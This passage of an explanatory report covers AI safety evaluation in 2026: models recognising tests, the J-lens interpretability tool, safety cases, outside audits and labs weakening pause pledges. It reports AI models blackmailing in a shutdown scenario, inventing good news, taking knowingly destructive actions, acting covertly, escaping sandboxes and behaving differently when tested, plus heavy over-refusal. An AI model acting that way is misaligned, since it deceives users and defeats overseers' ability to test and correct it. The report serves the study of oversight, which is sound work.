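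Anthropic has repeated the experiment on later models, with broadly similar results. Suppressing awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions from a business customer, according to a passage quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6*, a post on the blog thezvi. Anthropic took this to mean that the model might help with misuse more often than its tests suggested. It also offered a more innocent explanation, that the model may recognise misuse partly by considering whether a request is genuine, and might do this with real customers too.

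With Opus 4.7, suppression increased deception by more than it had in earlier models, though Anthropic still considered the effect modest. Anthropic later reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use. If a model can make that distinction, its developer can't rule out different behaviour after release just by counting how often the model mentions a test. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic underestimated evaluation awareness in that model and was more confident in some of its verdicts than its methods justified. It doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

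### Reading the words a model hasn't written

In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a tool that doesn't require researchers to choose a concept in advance. It is named after the Jacobian, a mathematical table of how small changes in one set of numbers affect another. The tool produces a ranked list of words that a model's activations make the model more likely to say, now or later.

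To build the lens for a given layer, the researchers calculate how a tiny change in the activations there would affect the activations at the final layer. They average this over 1,000 varied passages of text, so that the result reflects what an activation usually leads to and not what it did in one conversation. Leaving out some steps that rescale the numbers, the calculation is:

word scores = W × J × h

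Here h is the activation the researchers want to read, J is the average effect they calculated, and W is the part of the model that turns its final activations into a score for each token. The highest-scoring tokens are the readout.

These words seem to matter for only some kinds of thinking. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced a model's internal signal for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while it read a Spanish passage. The model answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, but when it continued the passage, it wrote in Spanish. Anthropic found that when researchers stopped a model from using these signals altogether, it could still chat normally but lost its ability to do more complicated reasoning.

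Gurnee and colleagues compare this to global workspace theory, which holds that a small amount of information in the human brain becomes available to many mental processes at once while the rest stays unconscious. The comparison has led to a debate about whether models are conscious, but a safety auditor can use the readouts without settling it.

In a well-known test, Claude works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Before Sonnet 4.5 had written a word, the readouts included "leverage", "threat" and "survival", as well as "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers suppressed words like "fake" and "fictional" in 180 runs across six versions of the test, the share of runs in which the model said the scenario was a test fell from 71 per cent to 3 per cent. Blackmail attempts rose from none to 13, or about 7 per cent of runs. In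 most of the other runs, the model still refused on ethical grounds.

The readouts also helped explain behaviour that looked deceptive. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.5, the auditor gave the model fake search results about Anthropic disbanding its interpretability team. The model left them out of its reply and made up some good news instead. The readout included many words such as "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that the model had taken the results for an attempt to manipulate it. This makes the omission look less sinister, though the model still gave false news in its reply.

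Gurnee and colleagues also tried the lens on the model from the auditing game. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens's readouts even for questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", and never appeared for a version of the model without the hidden objective. An auditor who saw those words might have guessed the objective quickly, but the researchers already knew the objective and therefore which words to count.

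### What outsiders made of the lens

Anthropic asked Nanda to review the research before publication. He accepted its central claim, that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory that the lens can partly read. He expected the lens to be useful for suggesting explanations of odd behaviour, and wanted to try it on Google's Gemini. He was less convinced that it could confirm an explanation. He expected many false positives and did not expect the lens to flag everything important, but said that hardly any existing interpretability technique would meet that standard.

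Nanda also had doubts about the blackmail experiment, because suppressing words such as "fake" may partly just stop the model from writing them. A model that can't write "this is fake" in its reasoning is less likely to act on that thought, whether or not the lens has found the place where the model recognises a test. He still thought the experiment showed some real effect, because the model had never attempted blackmail before the suppression, even in runs where it didn't mention a test.

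Nanda and two junior researchers repeated parts of the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. They reproduced some results, including those on how the model handles different languages, but not others, on poetry and arithmetic. Nanda thought this might be because they had made mistakes or because Qwen was a weaker model. Building a rough version of the lens for a much larger Qwen model took about an hour on eight chips, so cost is unlikely to stop outsiders from using the method. But they need access to the model's weights, which only the developer can provide for Claude, GPT or Gemini.

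This falls some way short of Amodei's goal for 2027. With only months to go, Nanda valued one of Anthropic's newest tools mainly as a source of ideas for auditors to check by other means.

### What a clean result is worth

Interpretability is better at finding problems than at showing that there are none. Suppose, for example, that 100 of every 1,000 models have a hidden harmful aim, and that a tool detects 60 of them, misses 40, and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 900, which is 45 models.

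| Result | Models with a hidden aim | Models without one | Share with a hidden aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 60 | 45 | 57% |
| No alarm | 40 | 855 | 4.5% |

An alarm raises the chance of a hidden aim from 10 per cent to 57 per cent, which would justify a serious investigation. A clean result lowers it only from 10 per cent to 4.5 per cent, which is worthwhile, but few people would release a very powerful model on that basis.

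The calculation also depends on knowing that the tool detects 60 per cent of hidden aims. If it detected only 20 per cent, a clean result would leave the chance of a hidden aim at 8.6 per cent, and the scan would be nearly worthless. Researchers can't measure the true rate on commercial models, because nobody knows which of them have hidden aims. They can measure it on models with planted objectives, as in the auditing game. But Nanda warned that this kind of training can leave a model overly focused on its narrow subject, which may make planted objectives easier to find than ones that arise naturally.

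The tools also cover only part of what a model computes. The J-lens can identify only concepts that fit in a single token, so an auditor has to notice that "prompt" and "injection" belong together. Its readouts are lists of words without grammar, so "blackmail" might mean that the model is planning blackmail, rejecting it or just reading about it. Some readouts make no sense to the researchers. The signals that the lens reads matter less for routine tasks, so Gurnee and colleagues accept that a well-practised misaligned behaviour might not show up in them.

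A developer can reduce these problems by using several tools that make different mistakes. If a probe, the J-lens and the chain of thought all indicate that a model is lying, the evidence is much stronger than it would be from any one of them alone. Combining clean results is riskier, because all three tools might miss the same thing. Researchers could study this by planting objectives that they expect to be hard to find, without telling auditors whether a given model has one.

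### What weight the findings have carried

System cards for recent Claude models contain a good deal of interpretability research, but it is hard to find a case where an interpretability finding clearly changed a decision by Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind to release or withhold a model. Such cases may have gone unseen, since companies rarely publish the options they rejected. A worrying finding might also lead a company to retrain a model long before outsiders hear of it.

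Anthropic's documents suggest that interpretability has mostly supported or qualified the company's conclusions. The Opus 4.6 system card groups the conclusions of Anthropic's release process under four headings: autonomy, weapons, cyberattacks, and whether time pressure had affected the tests. According to the technology site All Things How, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 before it had fully resolved the finding about deception.

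More troublingly, the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic's interpretability research indicated that the model was aware, as it acted, that it was doing something wrong. That makes an innocent mistake less likely, and a developer might delay a release because of it. But Anthropic released the models and judged the alignment risk of Fable 5 to be very low. It may have had good reasons, since it also found that Mythos 5's behaviour was about as well aligned as Opus 4.8's.

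Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 then relied on that judgement, arguing in part that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new concerning properties. This is a sensible way to save effort, but any mistake about Fable 5 would carry over to Opus 5.

In September, in the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment from very low to low. It attributed the change to a few real break-ins during cybersecurity tests, which had made it less certain about how its models behave. Years of work on reading models' internals had not prompted that change. Incidents probably deserve more weight than evidence from a model's internals, because they show what the model did when it had the opportunity. But a company that waits for incidents learns about a problem only after it has done some harm, and Amodei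 had hoped that interpretability would give earlier warning.

### Whether detection can prevent anything

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index questioned the industry's reliance on interpretability and chain-of-thought monitoring because "detection is not prevention". The institute advised Anthropic to take prevention as seriously as detection. Shortly before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let a test continue after an alert, which supports the reviewers' criticism.

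The objection is less convincing as an argument against the tools. A probe that stops a run before the model can act prevents harm, and a scan before release could too if the company had promised in advance to hold back a model that failed. The labs mostly lack such a commitment. Anthropic, for instance, could say how large an increase in misbehaviour under steering would delay a release. It would have to choose the number carefully, because the result varies so much depending on which signal researchers suppress.

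Interpretability can also suggest new ways to train a model. Gurnee and colleagues reasoned that if a model thinks partly in words it might say, then changing what it would say about its situation might change how it acts. They interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 mid-task and trained it to give thoughtful answers to questions such as what the most honest next step would be, but never trained it on the tasks themselves.

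They then tested it without interruptions. In one test, the model had to report on work in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and invented one. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. In another, it played a professional with secret instructions to mislead people, and its deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05. When the researchers suppressed the ethical words that training had added to the readouts, the scores rose to 0.22 and 0.23. So the training seems to have worked largely by changing the signals the lens reads.

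That is an encouraging result on a small model, but it carries a risk also known from the chain of thought: training that changes what a model represents internally can also change what an auditor sees. After this training, words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared more often in Haiku's readouts, and its behaviour also improved. Another model might learn to produce such words in its readouts without behaving better, and an auditor would then need a tool that had not been used in the training.

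## What evidence is enough, and who should check it?

Tests, written reasoning and readings of a model's internal signals all leave gaps, so a developer has to combine them into an argument that its model is safe. Someone then has to decide whether that argument is good enough.

### The parts of a safety case

Such an argument is called a safety case. Engineers in safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power already used safety cases (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers write them too, because a developer should be able to explain why it thinks its system is safe enough.

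A safety case starts from one claim and divides it into sub-claims. Each sub-claim needs evidence and answers to rebuttals, which are reasons the evidence might mislead. Suppose Heron's developer claims that Heron won't significantly help anyone make a biological weapon if people can use it only through the developer's own service.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Rebuttal | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards block nearly all harmful requests | A hired team failed to get past the repaired classifier in four weeks | A real attacker may have longer | Account monitoring detects repeated attempts within a day |
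| Nobody can run Heron without the safeguards | A security firm failed to reach the weights | An employee could copy them | No employee can get access to them alone |

Readers can find the weak step in this argument. If the monitoring takes a month to detect an attacker, the answer to the first rebuttal fails, and so does the main claim. A system card could report the same results without explaining what they prove. The claim also applies only under certain conditions, so if the developer later published Heron's weights, the second sub-claim would be false and the developer would need a new case.

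The format can't make a bad argument good. The developer usually chooses the claim, the evidence and the rebuttals, and can leave out any rebuttal it can't answer.

### Three ways to argue that a model is safe

A developer can argue that a model isn't capable of serious harm, that safeguards would prevent such harm, or that the model can be trusted not to try.

The argument that a model lacks a dangerous ability is the easiest of these to support. If a model can't write a working exploit even with every tool its testers can provide, it hardly matters whether the classifiers work. But the argument gets weaker as models improve, and the tests stop being useful once models score near the top. By early 2026 Anthropic's models scored near the top on most of its tests of autonomous work. In August the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence,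 because its models had also reached the top of its best task-based tests, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

The developer then has to rely more on its safeguards. A model that is unable to cause a harm can't cause it in any way, including ways nobody has thought of, whereas safeguards have to work against each of them. The August report also disclosed a gap in Anthropic's classifiers that the company had missed for eleven months. Because of the gap, Anthropic revised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons for the worse. A safety case written in those months could have relied on a safeguard that wasn't fully working, without anyone who wrote or read it knowing.

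The argument from trust is that a model would behave well even if it had the chance to misbehave. OpenAI doesn't yet rely on this argument during training. It said in November that it depends heavily on isolation and monitoring at that stage, and gives more weight to a model's good behaviour as the model gets wider access. Giving good behaviour more weight later makes sense if the evidence for trusting the model has improved by release, but much of that evidence comes from tests.

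The other two arguments also become harder to support as models become more capable. A model that is better at hacking is better at escaping a sandbox, and one that understands its situation better is more likely to recognise a test.

### What 300 clean runs can prove

Suppose Heron's developer gives it 300 tasks in which it could break out of its sandbox, and it never does. If the true chance of a break-out is p on each run, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The developer can look for the value of p at which a clean result would be a 5 per cent fluke:

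(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

Statisticians call this a 95 per cent upper bound. The developer can be fairly confident that Heron breaks out in less than 1 per cent of runs. But over 1,000,000 runs by customers and staff, a 1 per cent rate would mean 10,000 break-outs. The real number might be zero, and the test can't distinguish between the two.

A version of Heron that broke out once in every 1,000 runs would pass this test about 74 per cent of the time (0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74), then break out about 1,000 times in the million runs. To lower the bound to one break-out in a million runs, the developer would need about 3,000,000 clean runs, which is more than the million it is trying to predict. Even a low rate matters because a single failure can spread, as it did at OpenAI in July.

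The developer can learn more from 300 runs by making them harder than real work. If break-outs were ten times as likely in the test as in ordinary use, 300 runs without one would put the ordinary rate below about 0.1 per cent. The developer would still have to justify the factor of ten, and it has probably never seen a break-out in ordinary use to compare with.

### When the model recognises the test

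The calculation assumes that Heron behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models had begun to distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. In one experimental training run, Apollo Research and OpenAI saw signs of test awareness in the model's reasoning rise from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent.

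If Heron always behaves well when it recognises a test, only the runs in which it doesn't recognise the test are evidence of how it behaves in real use. The table shows how the bound changes when only those runs are counted, assuming they are otherwise typical.

| Test runs that Heron recognises | Runs that count | Upper bound on the failure rate | Possible failures in 1,000,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
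| None | 300 | 1.0% | About 10,000 |
| 20% | 240 | 1.2% | About 12,000 |
| 90% | 30 | 9.5% | About 95,000 |
| All | 0 | None | Any number |

If the model recognises 20 per cent of the runs as tests, the evidence is only slightly weaker. But the developer doesn't know which row of the table applies, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The unrecognised runs may also be atypical. The scenarios most likely to elicit misbehaviour tend to look the most staged, so the runs that count as evidence could be the ones unlikely to elicit it.

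Training against bad behaviour can run into the same problem. In 2025 Apollo and OpenAI trained the reasoning model o3 not to act covertly, for example by hiding information from its user. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent, but the trained model's output also referred more often to being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model recognising tests better. Running more tests of the same kind wouldn't resolve this, because the model could recognise those too.

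### What the labs offer as proof

Anthropic publishes the most complete arguments. Its risk reports take each type of threat in turn, describe what its models can do and how they behave, set out the safeguards and give an overall level of risk. The August 2026 report ran to 186 pages. It covered events only up to 15 July, a month before publication (thezvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, could have requested an outside review of the report but had not.

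OpenAI wants developers to make the safety argument earlier. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), it proposed that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge in ways that make AI harder to analyse than an aircraft or a reactor.

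*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, Bu's report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's procedure. Someone outside the group that wrote the safety case writes a dissent that looks for weaknesses in it and independently estimates the risk, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If staff don't acknowledge a high-priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. A newly found problem that might invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, must trigger a plan to pause all affected runs.

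These are good rules. One doubtful reviewer can veto a run, and the automatic pause doesn't depend on anyone being willing to stop an important experiment. But everyone with a veto is an OpenAI executive. The guidelines would open the safety cases to internal overseers and give auditors enough access to verify them. They also include a promise to publish the findings of investigations into serious incidents. So Anthropic lets outsiders read its argument after it has acted, while OpenAI proposes to have its argument ready beforehand but mostly keep it inside the company. A lab could prepare its safety case before each training run and publish an edited version once the run ends.

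Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework calls for a safety case review before the company releases a model that has reached one of its thresholds. It extends the review to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), internal councils approve the response when a model reaches a warning level. This approach falls between the other two companies' in timing, but it applies only after Google DeepMind has decided that a model is near or past a threshold.

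xAI offers a test score in place of an argument. Its August 2025 framework accepted a model that gave dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts what it believes. Grok 4 did so 43 per cent of the time and passed. The rule is at least clear enough for an outsider to check, but it's hard to see how a model that lies in 43 per cent of such cases supports any claim that it can be trusted. Meta came to the question late. Its original framework left misalignment out. The Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which it published with its Muse Spark model in April 2026, added loss of control as a risk, and Meta reported on that risk for Muse Spark.

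### How a survey of 16 people carried a risk report

METR has examined several of Anthropic's arguments in detail. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), METR agreed with the company that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places.

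A third review, published in May 2026, was less favourable. It covered the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research, that AI research was a good early indicator for other fields, and that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was therefore very low. The table shows METR's verdict on the main steps of this argument, from its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

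| Anthropic's claim | METR on the reasoning | Did METR agree with the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Yes |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Yes |
| The same would hold if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Yes |

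Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees because its tests could no longer rule out the ability. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance of less than 50 per cent, so an employee who thought the chance was 40 per cent would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 1 per cent.

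Five participants at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them individually and concluded that they had misread the threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. METR (2026) learned from its correspondence with the company that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic was expected to correct this in the public report.

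METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it had only summaries of the conversations. It objected to following up only with people whose answers implied more risk. It also noted that the survey's title and opening line told employees their answers would help decide whether the model had reached a threshold, and that a heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". People are also poor judges of how AI affects their own work. In an earlier METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had made them 19 per cent slower.

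The argument had a more basic problem. AI might carry out all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction of research. That wouldn't be full automation, but it could speed up progress enough to cause the same dangers. Anthropic also hadn't shown that AI research would be automated before dangerous work in other fields was.

METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion largely because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report. METR had measured the model itself, and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without anyone credibly reporting that it had automated a dangerous field. That evidence didn't exist when Anthropic released the model, and METR would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone. A company that releases a model on an inadequate argument and turns out to be right is at least partly lucky, and it can't count on the same luck with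 a more capable model.

### Who has checked the labs so far

METR is one of several outside checkers, and they have worked on very different terms.

| Check | Access | Independence | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic testing each other, 2025 | Models already on sale, with some safeguards relaxed | Direct competitors | Each published its own findings |
| METR's test of GPT-5, 2025 | The model before release, its reasoning, and answers from OpenAI | Takes no payment, but receives access and computing credit from labs | OpenAI had to approve the report |
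| UK AI Security Institute's test of GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | The model before release, with classifiers off | Government body | Has published results |
| METR's study of four companies, early 2026 | Internal models and their full reasoning | As above | Companies approved the release of non-public evidence, but couldn't edit METR's text |
| METR's review of the February risk report, 2026 | Unpublished supporting evidence | As above | Anthropic could veto publication |

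None of these checkers could block a release. The US government did force Fable 5 off the market in June, but it used export controls and acted only after Anthropic had released the model.

The tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models, published in August 2025, show that rivals can assess each other fairly. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to cooperate with misuse, such as requests for help planning attacks, but that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as Claude in most of its tests. OpenAI found that the Claude models resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and refused up to 70 per cent of questions in a test of factual accuracy, which kept their errors down but made them less useful.

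*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Elon Musk proposed something similar for models before release, with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several Chinese companies testing one another's models. Competitors have the skill and the motive to find faults, but they also have a reason to exaggerate a fault that would delay a rival, or to overlook one in the hope of the same treatment later. They could also learn a good deal about a rival's model from early access. Testing by rivals would therefore be useful alongside independent testing, but a poor replacement for it.

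METR's pre-release tests now depend on more than the model's performance. For GPT-5, METR used AI to review the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance, and asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist". OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). Asking OpenAI was sensible, since some facts about training don't show up in a test, but it also means that METR's independent evaluation relied partly on OpenAI's own statements.

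For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR obtained better terms from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It gave each company a private report, and the companies then decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose. According to METR, as quoted in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies "had no editorial control" over the public version. METR also stated that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions except where the report noted it, so readers could tell roughly how much they were missing.

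Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review of the February risk report. It didn't, and it made no redactions, but a veto can affect a review even if it is never used, because a reviewer who wants to publish has a reason to soften criticism that might lead the company to block the whole report. METR wants future agreements to limit the company to redacting sensitive information. Anthropic did let METR disclose throughout that the review was taking place, so outsiders could at least have noticed if it was never published.

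METR's finances make it more independent than an auditor paid by the company it audits. According to its *Featured Research* page, it doesn't accept compensation for its risk assessments, but companies provide access and computing credit that it also uses for its own research. A lab that disliked a report could withdraw both. METR has tested DeepSeek's and Alibaba's open-weight models without the companies' involvement, but it needs a company's permission to test a closed model.

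### What METR found inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, details of computing use and training efficiency, and internal staff surveys. It also interviewed about 15 key employees, though some sensitive subjects were off limits, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

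METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times. It thought that Anthropic's use of AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Staff told METR that AI was mostly assisting people and rarely doing research on its own. METR had criticised Anthropic's February argument for leaving out a similar possibility, though by October the company had much better models.

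METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data. The public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. No outsider could have discovered this from the published report.

The finding matters for Anthropic's rules, which set a threshold at double the normal rate of progress. Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' report and thought Anthropic had already crossed that threshold. An estimate of about two, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3, doesn't settle whether she is right, but it puts the burden on Anthropic to show why the threshold doesn't apply. The company promised its own analysis.

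The public can't check METR's reasoning either. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and to disclose whether they depended on redacted material. But its full report was about 100 pages long, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a text that uncutnews.ch republished in German as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR acknowledged that people would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. The removed evidence matters more because METR's staff disagreed about how to interpret the evidence they had.

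Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". That is a fair reason to keep the details from competitors, but a weaker one to keep them from a government agency or a second reviewer bound to secrecy. Either could tell the public whether METR's conclusions follow from the evidence.

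### Evaluators with badges, and who could say no

McCandlish distinguished METR's review from the embedded evaluators that Anthropic had promised in September. That month, Amodei proposed that leading labs give outside assessors "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. He committed Anthropic to this whatever its rivals did, and Altman said OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). OpenAI's November agreement with METR and three other assessors followed from that promise. Rubio-Licht reports that OpenAI also supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require embedded evaluators.

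An evaluator who works on site all year can see decisions as staff make them. An evaluator at OpenAI in late June might have seen the alert about agents searching the research network and argued for stopping the test, while a reviewer who arrived in August could only explain what had gone wrong. But someone who works beside a company's staff every day may come to share their assumptions, so evaluators should probably rotate between companies.

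Access alone wouldn't have stopped that test. The evaluator would also have needed the right to raise an objection with someone in authority, and to publish it if the company ignored it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wanted agreed measurements, a way to report failed checks to affected outsiders, and a duty for companies to fix the problems testers find. An industry standards body might supply some of these.

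Illinois will require audits by law from 2028. Companies won't be able to end these audits after an embarrassing finding, which is an advantage over every arrangement described so far. How much the audits achieve will depend on the standard auditors use. If they check only whether a company has followed its own framework, a company with a weak framework will pass easily. The 2028 start is also late for an industry whose leading models have been changing every few months.

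On 30 November, Amodei called for "rigorous, mandatory testing" by government agencies or organisations they license, WPXI reported. He also wanted the law to block the training or release of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Such a law would give outsiders a power that no lab has given them voluntarily, but a licensed tester would need enough time to use it. METR began its official review of the February risk report on 6 March and delivered it on 27 April. By then, Anthropic had given selected partners Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that the review didn't cover.

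## Should a lab stop when it falls short, even if rivals do not?

No outside assessor could block a release in 2026, so the public depended on the labs to stop voluntarily when their safeguards were inadequate. In their first frameworks, the labs promised to do so. Most of the leading labs have since made their requirements depend partly on what their competitors do.

### How the promises weakened

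Under its original 2023 policy, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024 it widened this exception to cover any rival that had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), traced this change and found five other companies whose frameworks explicitly or implicitly refer to rivals' models.

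| Company | Wording in force in October 2025 | Latest known change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It "might decide to lower" its safeguards, since the added risk "would be small" | Replaced in February 2026 |
| OpenAI | It "could adjust accordingly" if this "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk" | Rewrite announced in August 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Some measures work "only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection" | None known |
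| Meta | A model is critical only if the harm "would not occur without this particular model" | New framework in April 2026 |
| Microsoft | It compares a model with existing tools, including "currently available open-weights models" | None known |
| Amazon | It looks for help "in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools" | None known |

OpenAI's clause is the most demanding. It requires the company to confirm rigorously that a rival has released or developed such a model without comparable safeguards, announce any change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Meta's wording instead puts the comparison into the threshold. If two companies released equally dangerous models, each could argue that the harm would occur even without its own model, and neither model would count as critical.

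In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped the promise to pause when safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company now decides at its own discretion whether to pause.

The Future of Life Institute found in its summer index that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause even if rivals did not. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" that had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The timing supports them, since the labs loosened their promises as their models approached the point where those promises would be expensive to keep. In Anthropic's defence, openly revising a promise is better than leaving one in place that the company no longer intends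 to keep.

### Why a lab might wait for its rivals

Suppose Heron's developer and one rival both have models that could help with a serious cyberattack, and neither has adequate safeguards. This table gives invented figures for the chance of such an attack within a year.

| | Rival carries on | Rival stops |
|---|---|---|
| **Heron's developer carries on** | 10% | 9% |
| **Heron's developer stops** | 9% | 1% |

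If the developer stops alone, most attackers switch to the rival's model and the risk falls by only one percentage point. The developer also loses customers, staff and influence over industry standards to a company that may be less careful. The rival can reason the same way, so both continue and the risk stays at 10 per cent, although they could cut it to 1 per cent by stopping together.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does, but this may be too pessimistic. In the example, stopping removes one point of risk if the rival carries on and eight points if the rival has stopped. A developer willing to give up its lead to remove five points of risk would therefore stop if it were sure the rival would too. Such labs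 mainly need reliable information about each other, whereas labs in a true prisoner's dilemma would break any agreement they could break without a penalty.

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had each endorsed the option of a pause, but only if many companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on verifiable terms. The Future of Life Institute noted that none of these proposals defined what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide.

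The figures change when the danger comes from the model itself. Suppose each model has an independent 5 per cent chance of escaping control and causing a disaster. If both run, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.95², or about 9.8 per cent. If only Heron's developer stops, the chance falls to 5 per cent, a reduction of almost half. Williams and colleagues make a similar point and add that several escaped models might make one another more dangerous. The argument for waiting is therefore weakest for misalignment, which prompted most of OpenAI's pauses in 2026.

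### How one lab's standard can lower everyone's

Before a lab lowers its safeguards to match a rival's, it has to establish that the rival's model is as dangerous as its own and has weaker safeguards, and that doing so would add little risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that labs can do this reliably. Companies have trouble rating their own models, and they keep some of their safeguards secret from one another. Labs also have an incentive to judge a rival's safeguards weak when that judgment would save them money.

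Even if a lab is right about its rival, lowering its own safeguards adds no misuse only if attackers already know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. According to the brief, the first two conditions are questionable and the third is unlikely to hold.

In an invented example, three labs each block 99 per cent of harmful requests. A newcomer releases an equally capable model that blocks 90 per cent. The three labs cut their own rate to 91 per cent, which lets through nine times as many harmful requests as before but is still more protective than the newcomer's rate, as OpenAI's clause requires. If another newcomer blocks only 80 per cent, the three could drop to 81 per cent and let through nineteen times as many as they did originally. OpenAI's clause would also require it to judge that the overall risk had not meaningfully increased,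 but each lab would be judging its own small contribution.

The brief describes a sudden version of this decline, set off by one careless company, and a gradual one in which nobody adds up the small increases in risk. It points out that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety measures by arguing that a competitor had caused more deaths. A baseline with a fixed date avoids the problem because new releases don't move it. For example, OpenAI assesses biological weapons risk against the tools available in 2021.

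### The case for stopping alone

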